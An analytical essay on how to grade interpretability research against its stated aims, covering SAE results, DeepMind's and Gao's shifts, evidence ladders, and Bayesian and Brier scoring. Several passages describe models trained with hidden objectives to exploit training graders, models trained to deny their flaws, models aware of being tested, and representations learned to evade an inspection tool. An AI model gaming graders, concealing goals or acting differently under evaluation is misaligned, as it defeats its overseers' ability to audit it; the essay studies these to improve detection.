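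Olah fairly claimed progress rather than a solution, and he did not replace a hard problem with easier ones. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), he had already named scalability as a challenge beyond superposition. But missing features are better seen as the unfinished part of the original problem, since a solution meant a complete list of features. Olah also wrote of "the basic form of superposition" as something that used to hold back other work. This phrase narrows the aim from finding all features to finding enough to work with, and he did not compare the narrower aim with the 2022 definition. A strict grader would record the 2022 aim as unmet and the scope as narrowed.

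An earlier statement from Anthropic also needed grading. In October 2023, after its first success with SAEs on a small language model, the company said that the next main obstacle to interpreting large ones was engineering and no longer science. Scaling SAEs up did turn out to be mostly engineering. But nine months later, most of Olah's hurdles were scientific questions. The October statement was perhaps literally true, since it covered only the next obstacle, but many readers must have taken it to mean that the hard science was over.

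The same update contains a revision that Olah handled better. The 2022 paper had defined a linear representation as one in which each feature is a single direction in the model's activations. Other researchers then found features that need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week, which form a circle. Olah replied that the old definition had combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly. He kept only the second claim, which means roughly that a model combines features by adding them and makes a feature stronger by scaling it up.

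Olah's new definition could look like the evasion that Lakatos called monster-barring, but it is better because it could still turn out to be wrong. In *Proofs and Refutations*, which Olah recommends in the note, Lakatos describes how mathematicians defended Euler's rule that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces always equal 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Some mathematicians responded that this was not a proper solid, which saved the rule but taught them nothing. Olah, by contrast, wrote that the field would have to start again if features do not add and scale as his definition requires. He also quoted the old wording in full and admitted that the 2022 paper had promised an appendix on features with several dimensions that never appeared.

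### DeepMind's failed prediction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team scaled back its SAE research in March 2025, after a prediction failed. In December of that year, it gave up the aim of complete reverse-engineering.

Smith and colleagues had expected SAE probes to have an advantage only on unfamiliar data, because these probes would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data, such as question marks that appear only in the harmless examples. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe would have an AUROC of 1.

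The linear probe scored 1.0 on its training data, 1.0 on new data of the same kind and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. To find out how much relevant information an SAE throws away, the team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These probes scored lower than the ordinary one by the following amounts:

| Data | Original SAE | SAE with further training on chat data |
|---|---|---|
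| Training data | 0.00087 | 0.0013 |
| New data of the same kind | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| Unfamiliar data | 0.048 | 0.039 |

With the original SAE, the loss on unfamiliar data, where the team had hoped the SAE would help, was about 27 times the loss on new data of the familiar kind. If these figures are also AUROC, the SAE probe ranked about one in 20 pairs of requests in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe.

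The prediction had little room to succeed, though, because the linear probe scored 0.999 and even a perfect SAE probe could have beaten it by only 0.001. The task could still show a disadvantage, so the result is good evidence that SAE probes generalise worse on this task, but weaker evidence about harder tasks on which linear probes struggle.

Afterwards, the team became less sure that the prediction had followed from the theory. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even an ideal SAE might lose the comparison. A commenter on the post suggested that the SAE had perhaps found the model's own concept of harm, which differs slightly from the one behind the human labels. Explanations like these can excuse almost any failed prediction, but the commenter also proposed testing this one by using SAE features to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether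 it will refuse a request after reading only part of it. If the explanation is right, SAEs should do better at this task. If someone ran the test and this new prediction held, it would count as progress in Lakatos's sense.

The team called its results "disheartening" but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. Rather than use its doubts to protect SAEs, it pointed to other groups' poor results on probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). One of those groups, Kantamneni and colleagues, had revised its findings. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about their study, described the results as "now substantially more negative" than in a post a few months earlier. The researchers reported this even though they "really wanted SAEs to win".

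### A new measure and a dropped aim

The team took a larger second step in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it replaced the aim of complete reverse-engineering with solving problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. It had mostly tracked approximation error, or how far SAE reconstructions fall short, but now wanted to judge all interpretability work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal on future ones.

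The team answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether it was just giving up, and conceded that in a strict sense it was. It was disappointed because approximation error showed no sign of going away, and because models often compensate when researchers disable one of their parts, which makes such experiments hard to interpret. It also graded its old prediction about SAE probes as "by and large" false. A footnote mentions a counterexample, a study in which SAEs made better classifiers of personal information, though not when the data were only in English.

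A change of measure is suspicious if the results were bad on the old measure and look good on the new one. SAEs had not done well on the old one. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated that inserting a single state-of-the-art SAE into a language model usually makes it perform like a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. There is also independent evidence that the old measure was a poor guide. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The team had a good reason to change its measure, and the change did not make SAEs look better.

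Changing an aim after the results arrive may make the team's other work look better. The post recommends that researchers explore freely for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a proxy task that confirms what they found. It says that fitting the task to the findings afterwards is fine, which comes close to outcome switching. If researchers can choose from ten tasks, and a worthless idea has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck on each, it has about a 40% chance of succeeding on at least one.

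The post does set some limits. Researchers should state the result of the task without using interpretability concepts, and they should move on if an honest search turns up no task. In one example, researchers studying why models make things up came across SAE features that seem to indicate whether a model recognises a person or thing. They then showed that changing these features could make the model invent answers or say it did not know. The post acknowledges that there are many ways to find a direction that interferes with a model's "I don't know", but argues that this one is more interesting because the search that found it had nothing to do with refusing to answer. That is a good reason to take the idea seriously, but a grader should not count it as confirmed until it has passed a test chosen in advance.

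### Gao's case for the ambitious aim

A few days later, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the aim that DeepMind's team had dropped. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) gave two reasons for trying to understand networks fully. First, understanding makes it easier to tell what is going on when several explanations fit a model's behaviour, for instance when it may be scheming. Gao compared this to finding a fault in a program with a proper debugger, which shows every step, instead of printing a few values and guessing. Second, advanced AI will probably look very different from today's models, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

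Gao also denied that the ambitious aim lacks good measures. Researchers can replace part of a model with whatever their explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs as well. Or they can disable everything outside the circuit (the group of parts) that supposedly produces a behaviour. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker tests and try to progress to stricter ones. The zero scores make failure unusually easy to recognise, but relying on weaker tests lets researchers pick whichever one their method happens to pass.

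As evidence of progress, Gao compared his team's newer method with a 2022 circuit for a simple behaviour. The 2022 circuit contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels in all, and left out another major part of the network. The newer method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and its circuits pass a slightly stricter test. A team trying to rescue a failed aim would be more likely to loosen its test. However, the new circuits come from models that the team trained from scratch to be easy to interpret, which is a narrower scope than explaining the models people actually use. Gao disclosed this in a footnote and guessed that the method could be extended to existing models.

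His argument implies that a focus on task scores can draw researchers away from understanding. Methods that work today score well even if nobody can explain them. Richard Ngo made a similar point in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He feared that work on problems such as models behaving differently when tested would drift from science towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

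DeepMind's own post provides some of the best support for this worry in its description of how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works. One of that team's projects began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model that seemed to represent it. They then turned to tasks, such as making the model harder to jailbreak. The DeepMind team concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with tasks, but argues that this freedom suits a team with unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and that most researchers have neither.

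A commenter on Gao's post identified a problem with the ambitious aim, too. Full understanding is probably impossible if it means that a person can answer any question about a model, because the model contains too much detail. If it only means that people's answers will be more reliable than those from simpler methods, the aim is hard to distinguish from DeepMind's approach. Supporters could move from the first meaning to the second without anyone noticing.

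Testing each side's predictions could settle part of this dispute. If Gao is right, circuits from small, transparent models should help explain an existing model. His next target, a fully interpretable version of OpenAI's early model GPT-1, is concrete enough that he could clearly fail to reach it, although he set no date. If DeepMind's team is right, methods that do best on today's proxy tasks should still do best on the next generation of models.

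### Do critics move the bar?

Critics can also change their demands. A supporter of interpretability might describe the changes this way. Critics first said the methods worked only on toy models. When SAEs worked on large models, critics said the results were not useful. When researchers found uses, critics said simpler methods did just as well.

These are demands for different things, namely a realistic setting, a practical purpose and a fair comparison. A result can meet any one of them without the others:

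| Result | Real model? | Practical task? | Better than simpler methods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit for modular addition | No | No | Not tested |
| SAE features that stop a model using certain search patterns in code | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| SAE probe for harmful intent | Yes | Yes | No |
| SAE features used to find faults in a dataset | Yes | Yes | No, about equal |
| SAE classifier for personal information | Yes | Yes | Yes, except on English-only data |
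| Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Probably, but without an SAE |

A grader can tell whether a critic has moved the bar only by checking what that critic asked for, and when. Segerie already asked for a baseline in his 2023 essay. His later review challenges readers to name a technique that beats classical methods at a practical, non-toy task, which combines all three demands. Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, also argued in posts from early 2023 that interpretability should produce tools that can compete with other methods on real engineering problems. Neither of them moved the bar by asking for baselines in 2025, and people talked more about the other old demands because researchers had met one of them.

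A critic would have changed the standard by saying that success on a large model would be enough and then asking for more once it arrived. Segerie came closer to this when he doubted Sieve's result, the code experiment in the table. His doubts were reasonable, since Smith and colleagues also thought that such successes occurred mostly in niche or contrived settings. But a critic who leaves "toy" undefined can dismiss any success, much as the mathematicians dismissed the hollow cube.

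Casper avoided the problem by publishing ten predictions in May 2024, with probabilities, about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would and would not do. When the paper appeared later that month, he graded it against them and concluded that it had fallen short of his expectations. Readers can see that he set his standard before reading the paper, even if they think he expected too much.

Supporters can protect themselves in the same way. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, commented on the SAE results that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model should now change their minds. He said he had never held that hope, and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, rough and partial understanding should be useful already. This could sound like a convenient memory, so he quoted his earlier statements, including one from April 2024.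 Some were private messages, which outsiders cannot check, but they are still better evidence than his memory alone.

### A test for revisions

The cases above suggest three questions to ask about any revision. Did its authors announce, date and explain it? Did they grade the old aim before replacing it? Is it possible to miss the new aim? The table applies these questions to both supporters and critics.

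| Revision | Announced, dated and explained? | Old aim graded first? | Could the new aim fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah's five hurdles | Yes | No, he reported progress but did not compare it with the 2022 definition | Partly, since he named the problems but set no measure or date |
| Olah's new definition of a linear representation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepMind's cut in SAE research | Yes | Yes, with numbers | Partly, since its conditions for returning to SAEs are vague |
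| DeepMind's move to proxy tasks | Yes | Partly, since it admitted disappointment but did not measure the shortfall | Yes for tasks chosen in advance, hardly for tasks fitted afterwards |
| Gao's move to specially trained models | Yes, in a footnote | Yes, with a score of zero on the strictest tests | Partly, since he named a target but no date |
| Segerie's softer claim about auditing | Yes | Yes | Yes, because it now includes a baseline |

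All six revisions do well on the first question, as expected, since unannounced revisions are much harder to find. COMPare found unannounced revisions only because trials leave a public record of the researchers' plans. The second question separates the cases better. If the authors have not graded the old aim, the grader can often do so from the authors' figures, such as Olah's estimate of the missing features.

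An unmet aim still counts as a failure after a good revision. DeepMind's team deserves credit for its candour about reverse-engineering, but it did not achieve that aim. A team could also pass the test every year by announcing a new aim, grading the old one honestly and choosing something that might fail, and still fail at each new aim. By Lakatos's standard its programme would be degenerating, because none of its new predictions would have come true.

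## Aims met only on toy models: how much credit they earn

A team can also keep its aim but report success in an easier setting. For example, Anthropic's goal for 2027 is about problems in real models, but some of the best evidence that such problems can be found comes from models in which researchers planted them. Ignoring this evidence would discard useful information, but counting it in full would credit the team with something it has not yet done.

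### A ladder of evidence levels

An evidence level measures how close a result's setting is to the setting the aim was about. The ladder below has seven levels. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time.

| Level | Setting | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Toy model | The method can work where researchers can check every part of the answer |
| 2 | Small language model | It can cope with patterns learned from ordinary text |
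| 3 | Model organism with a planted flaw | It can help people find a flaw they were not told about |
| 4 | Hand-picked example in a frontier model | It has worked at least once at full scale |
| 5 | Cases the researchers did not pick | It works on typical cases |
| 6 | Win over baselines | It does something that simpler methods do not |
| 7 | Routine use | People with a job to finish keep choosing it |

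Each level rules out a less impressive explanation for success. A method at level 4 may still work only on the examples in the paper, and one at level 5 may work generally but do no better than asking the model a few questions.

### NASA's technology readiness levels

NASA grades technology on a similar scale. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, agency researcher Stan Sadin devised a seven-level scale in 1974, and NASA adopted the present nine levels in the 1990s. At technology readiness level (TRL) 1, someone proposes a use for basic science, such as a machine that makes electricity from hydrogen and oxygen. At TRL 9, the technology works as part of a larger system in real operation, as fuel cells did on the space shuttle. The saw-toothed edges that make some jet engines quieter moved up the scale in about seven years, a pace that a NASA manager called "almost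 meteoric".

Engineers assign a technology readiness level (TRL) by asking what was demonstrated and under what conditions. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion* has two rules that suit interpretability well. First, a system takes the level of its lowest part, and parts that nobody has yet combined rate lower as a unit than they do separately. Second, a proven technology drops from TRL 9 to TRL 5 when engineers move it to a new environment, at least until they have analysed how different the environment is. Every new model is a new environment for an interpretability tool, so a good record on an earlier model should not carry over automatically.

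The comparison is limited because engineers can measure whether a fuel cell produces electricity, but interpretability researchers often have no independent way to check what a model represents. NASA's scale also has no level for beating a simpler method. The office that runs NASA's Earth science technology programme says in *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* that information systems need more precise categories.

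### Hubinger's tech tree

NASA's scale ranks demonstrations by how realistic they are, while safety researcher Evan Hubinger ranked the problems themselves by difficulty in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). A tech tree is a diagram of which technologies must come before others.

Hubinger distinguishes best-case from worst-case transparency. With best-case transparency, researchers pick a part of the model and explain it. With worst-case transparency, they can answer questions about the whole model, such as whether it contains a certain algorithm anywhere. He treats deceptive models separately, by which he means models that only look aligned because they are playing along with their training. His eight levels fit into a grid:

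| | Understand the trained model | Understand how training produced it | Train on the tool's output without fooling the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen parts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Whole model, not deceptive | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Whole model, deceptive | 7 | 7 | 8 |

The last column covers a danger that the evidence ladder omits. Suppose a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and developers train the model until the tool stops showing this. At levels 3, 6 and 8, they could trust that the interest in gold coins had gone. With a weaker tool, the model might still have the interest but have learned to represent it in a way that the tool misses.

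Hubinger considered level 1 necessary for everything else but thought it would do little to solve alignment directly, since the unexplained parts could contain deception. He thought level 6 would put a solution within reach. He also warned that no level would be all or nothing, because researchers would solve different pieces of each at different times.

A grader should record both how hard a problem the aim sets and how realistic the evidence is, because a result can rate high on one and low on the other. Suppose a tool explained chosen parts of every new model better than any baseline, and auditors used it every week. It would reach the highest of the seven evidence levels but only level 1 of Hubinger's tree, and auditors still could not use it to rule out deception. If researchers instead learned to check a tiny image classifier for any property they liked, that result would rank high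 on Hubinger's tree but at the lowest evidence level.

### Historical results, 2023 and 2024

The standard example of success on a toy model is a 2023 study of modular addition by Neel Nanda and colleagues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts it among the work that extended circuit research from image networks to language-model architectures. Nanda's team trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 112 + 3 gives 2. They trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it eventually learned to answer the rest.

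The network had found a method based on trigonometry. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a handful of frequencies w, each a multiple of 2π/113, and combines two numbers with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

The network then favours the answer c that makes cos(w(a + b − c)) largest across the key frequencies w. For the correct c, every cosine equals 1. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed the key frequencies but not when they removed the others, which gave the explanation experimental support.

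The study largely met the aim of explaining that network. But the network performs only one task, and the researchers knew the right answer for every possible input. Neither is true of a chatbot that might be deceiving its users.

Later in 2023, Anthropic trained an SAE on a one-layer language model and split the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. The model was tiny, but it had learned from ordinary text, so the result belongs between levels 1 and 2. Many people doubted that the method would work on large models. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, which customers were already using.

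They trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of the model. Each explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations with fewer than 300 active features per token (a word or part of a word) on average. Many features were "dead", meaning that they did not switch on once in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features in the SAE | Dead features | Features left (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
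| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Amodei's figure of over 30 million features in this model therefore probably includes the dead ones.

To show that features meant what they seemed to mean, Templeton and colleagues began with four, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, scored about 1,000 activations of each, and the strongest activations nearly always matched the label. The team acknowledged that they had chosen features with straightforward meanings to make the scoring more reliable, and that the four were not representative. They also found it hard to measure how often a feature fails to activate when its concept is present, the error that would most worry an auditor looking for deception. They also examined randomly chosen features, so part of the evidence reaches level 5,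 but only on whether people can interpret the features. On usefulness for safety, the paper is at level 4.

### Planted flaws

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the auditing game that Amodei cited in his essay. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the automated graders used in training. The model developed dozens of odd habits as a result, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Four teams that knew neither the objective nor the training method then investigated the model. Three found the objective. The fourth was the only team without access to the model's weights and training data.

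Because the teams were blinded, they could not read the known answer into ambiguous evidence, a common weakness of work on toy models. But the game did not isolate what interpretability contributed, since the teams also questioned the model and searched its training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the interpretability tools had worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. In a real case, such data might be very rare or might not exist.

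The game also involved only one model with one objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. Each model learned its behaviour either from examples or from documents describing it, and then went through one of two kinds of training against confessing. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, which is a generous standard.

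With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write varied passages for the target to continue, and did not use the target's internals. SAEs added little for any type of model, and steering towards honesty reduced the rate to 22.3%. The five tools that used internals did help with models that had learned their flaw from documents and received the weaker training against confession, averaging 46.9% compared with 40.2% for chat. For models that had learned from examples, they made almost no difference.

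Success at level 3 therefore depends heavily on the method used to plant the flaw. This is equally true of the black-box tools, which use only inputs and outputs. The best of them succeeded in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on the hardest models.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which revealed good evidence in separate tests often failed to help the agent, because it used them too little or could not tell useful output from noise. NASA's rule about parts that nobody has combined fits this case. For example, *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that models trained to answer questions about another model's activations found a planted secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In AuditBench, the same kind of tool beat ordinary chat on only 8 of the 14 behaviours.

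### The strongest result of 2026

The best case for interpretability on a frontier model this year is probably the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied to Claude Opus 4.6. An NLA consists of two language models. One turns an activation h into a description in English, and the other tries to rebuild h from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction ĥ. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

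FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E means the average over many activations. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A high FVE does not mean that the descriptions are true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that FVE compares vectors rather than claims, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) objects that users still treat reconstruction as their main test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed NLAs, found that the descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. False claims about a model's reasoning would be harder to catch, since nobody can look up the answer. What auditors have done with NLAs is better evidence.

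Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA descriptions mentioned the language well before the switch, as if the model had inferred that it was the user's native language. The researchers suspected that some training examples had an English prompt but an answer still in the original language, and they found such examples. This flaw arose by accident in a frontier model, and the training data independently confirmed the diagnosis, which is rare in this field. However, the researchers chose the case, so it is at level 4. They also did not test how quickly someone without an NLA would have found the cause, and checking the data for mismatched languages seems fairly obvious.

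The study of whether Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested relied less on hand-picked cases. The researchers covered 16 evaluations, took descriptions from 50 random points in each transcript, and counted the model as aware if any description indicated it. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the model was aware on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, though it never said so in that test. The rate for ordinary conversations was below 1%.

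A transcript counts as aware if any one of 50 descriptions is flagged, so small errors add up. If each description had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, about 22% of transcripts would count as aware from false alarms alone. The low rate for ordinary conversations suggests that errors were rarer than this, although they may be more common on text that merely looks like an exam. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the team checked whether the measure changed as expected. For instance, it fell when they made the tests more realistic. This is good but indirect evidence at level 5.

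To compare NLAs with baselines, the team returned to the chocolate-loving model from 2025 and used AI agents as the auditors. Agents with an NLA found the hidden objective 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA clearly helped, but agents with one still usually failed, and the flaw was planted. Anthropic calls the game "a toy model of misalignment".

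NLAs have also reached level 7, at least at Anthropic. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, write that auditors commonly use them before a model's release. Dan Mossing works at Anthropic and is an author of the original NLA paper, so he would know how they are used there but is not a neutral judge of their value. The same paper cites a study in which NLAs were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a prompt change would alter a model's behaviour.

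Bazzani and Mossing also illustrate why a proven tool needs testing again on each new model. On Qwen3-8B, a small model, NLAs revealed things that the model could not reliably report when asked, such as the period a book was written in. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the period much more accurately from the text alone, so an NLA can add less.

### Where a single ladder misleads

The seven levels combine questions about the model, the choice of cases and the comparison. A result can do well on one of these and badly on another, so the highest level it reaches may be misleading.

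| Result | Model | Who or what determined the cases? | Better than a baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, 2023 (history) | Toy | The researchers | Not tested |
| SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 (history) | Released model | The researchers, with some random sampling | Not tested on a practical task |
| Auditing game, 2025 | Released model with a planted flaw | The team that planted the flaw | Not isolated |
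| Tools using internals in AuditBench, 2026 | Open model with planted flaws | The benchmark's designers | Better than chat on some models, worse than the best black-box tools |
| NLA and language switching, 2026 | Frontier model, accidental flaw | The researchers | Not tested |
| NLA and awareness of tests, 2026 | Frontier model | Random sampling within 16 evaluations | Not tested against a known answer |
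| NLA in the auditing game, 2026 | Released model with a planted flaw | An earlier study | Yes |

The NLA's win in the auditing game rates level 6 for its comparison and level 3 for its setting. Reporting only "level 6" would suggest that NLAs had beaten other methods at finding natural flaws in frontier models, which this experiment did not test.

Routine use is the most misleading level. Auditors may adopt a tool because it is convenient, or because their own company built it, long before anyone has shown that it improves their conclusions. NASA has less of this problem, since engineers can see whether a fuel cell in routine use on a spacecraft works.

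### Credit as a change in probability

A fairer basis for partial credit is how much a result changes the probability of the final aim. Take the aim of using interpretability to find most serious problems in frontier models, and suppose that a grader gives it a 20% chance of being reachable. Bayes' rule gives the probability after a result R:

P(A | R) = P(R | A) × P(A) / [P(R | A) × P(A) + P(R | not A) × P(not A)]

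Here A means that the aim is reachable. Besides the starting probability, the grader has to estimate how likely the result would be both if the aim were reachable and if it were not.

| Result | Likelihood if reachable | Likelihood if not | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a toy model | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48) = 27% |
| Win over baselines on cases nobody picked | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 75% |

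The toy success adds only 7 percentage points because researchers would probably have managed it whether or not the aim was within reach. The win over baselines was less likely to happen, but it adds 55 points because such a win would be very surprising if the aim were out of reach.

All of these inputs are illustrative and open to reasonable dispute. A critic might say that benchmarks often make new methods look better than they are and raise 0.05 to 0.3, so that the probability after a win is only 33%. A supporter of toy models might lower 0.6 to 0.3, so that the probability after a toy success is 43%. With both changes, the toy success would earn more credit than the win. But the two sides would at least know that they disagree about how often methods succeed in these settings and then fail on the real task, and they could check this against past methods.

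The change in percentage points also depends on the starting probability. A grader who started at 5% would move to 7% after the toy success and 39% after the win. Graders with different starting probabilities can compare results by dividing the likelihood of the result if the aim is reachable by its likelihood if the aim is not. This ratio is 1.5 for the toy success and 12 for the win, regardless of where the grader started. About six independent toy successes would match one win, but toy successes are seldom independent, because whatever made the first toy model easy to explain probably makes the next one easy too.

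Toy models are better for rejecting methods than for confirming them, because a method that cannot explain a network with one layer is unlikely to explain one with a hundred. With the same inputs, a failure would lower the probability from 20% to about 6%, twice as large a change as a success would bring.

Hand-picking can make evidence from a frontier model weaker than evidence from a toy model. Suppose a tool produces a convincing story for half of all cases if the aim is reachable, and for a tenth of them if it is not. Success on one randomly chosen case raises the probability that the aim is reachable from 20% to 56%. But if the researchers try 20 cases and publish the best, they would find a convincing story about 88% of the time even if the aim were unreachable. The published example then raises the probability to only 22%, less than the toy success did. A grader should therefore ask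 how many cases the researchers tried.

### When to be generous and when to be strict

Some sciences began with the study of simple systems. In the 1910s Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students worked out by studying fruit flies that genes lie on chromosomes, which turned out to be true of people too. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom explained the light given off by hydrogen, the simplest atom, but failed on helium, the next simplest. It still helped physicists develop quantum mechanics, which could explain both.

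The Bayes' rule calculation above treats a result only as evidence about whether an aim is reachable. As Bohr's case illustrates, a result can also bring the aim closer by giving other researchers a method to build on. The one-layer SAE of 2023 did this. SAEs later did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent, but they proved useful in the audit of Opus 4.6. In one test, a tool was set up to give the model the wrong answer to a sum, 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and the auditors confirmed this with a method that traces causes through SAE features. A grader can credit the 2023 work with a share of that success, but should give such credit only after the later work has succeeded.

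The case for strictness is that researchers tend to choose easy settings because their methods work there. This can happen without dishonesty, since a setting where nothing works rarely leads to a paper. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, DeepMind's team leaves toy models, tiny language models and model organisms off its list of useful settings because it considers them so artificial that researchers may end up studying quirks that will not generalise. The team still thinks such projects can be great, but holds them to a higher standard, requiring an especially convincing goal and a good task to measure progress towards it. It praises the 2025 auditing game, which used a model organism, as a real test of understanding. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) makes the narrower point that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

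Which side is right depends mainly on whether the simple system contains the difficulty that makes the real one hard. Fruit flies were a good guide to human heredity because both species have chromosomes. Hydrogen, which has only one electron, was a poor guide to helium, where the difficulty lay in how electrons affect one another. By this test, the one-layer language model deserves more credit than the modular-addition network because, though small, it represented many concepts in overlapping patterns, as large models do. The AuditBench models contain a version of another real difficulty, since they deny their flaws when asked. But they learned to do so from brief extra training, and a model that learned to hide something over the whole of its training might hide it quite differently.

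Generous credit also requires that the researchers chose the setting before they knew the method would work in it, and that someone later tries the harder case. The SAE work met the second condition within eight months. Three years after the modular-addition study, nobody has explained a frontier model in comparable detail, so a grader should now give that study less credit as a step towards such an explanation than it seemed to deserve in 2023.

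The stakes should affect what people do with a score but not the score itself. A funder could sensibly pay for more research on a method with a 27% chance of success. A company deciding whether to release a model that might be deceptive would need the method's chance of success to be well above 75%.

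## Adding up partial credit: how the formula changes the verdict

Even when graders agree on how much credit each aim deserves, the formula they use to combine the credits can determine whether the verdict is good or bad. Stephen Casper's ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper are a useful test case because he gave each one a probability, graded them all and published his formula.

### One list, two scores

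Casper made the predictions on May 5, 2024. The paper, which applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, came out on May 21, and he graded it that day in *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024). He judged that Anthropic had done items 1 to 3 and none of the others. The table shortens his wording, which appears in full in a later Manifold betting question, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

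| Item | What the paper might do | Probability | Done? | Points for the paper | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have people check whether the inputs that activate a feature look coherent | 99% | Yes | +0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | Change the model's behaviour by turning hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes | +0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 | 0.0400 |
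| 4 | Fine-tune the model through its SAE features better than standard methods can | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 5 | Show that running a model through its SAE removes unforeseen harmful abilities | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 6 | Find and fix a harmful behaviour that appeared in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 7 | Find and fix a flaw that did not appear in that data | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
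| 8 | Detect unusual inputs by how badly the SAE reconstructs them | 15% | No | −0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 9 | Train the model to withstand interference with its SAE features | 10% | No | −0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | Make arbitrary edits that nobody chose to suit the SAE | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Total | | 3.74 | 3 | −0.74 | 0.2226 |

Under Casper's formula, a paper earns 1 − p points for doing something to which he had given probability p, and loses p points for not doing it. If x is 1 for an item the paper did and 0 for one it did not, each item contributes x − p, and the total is

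Σ(x − p) = Σx − Σp = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

Casper's probabilities add up to 3.74, the number of items he expected the paper to do on average. It did 0.74 fewer, so he concluded that it had underperformed.

The last column grades Casper himself. The average of the squared errors is called the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Σ(p − x)² / 10 = 0.2226 / 10 ≈ 0.022.

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, so 0.022 is very good. Everything Casper thought more likely than not happened, and none of the other events he forecast did.

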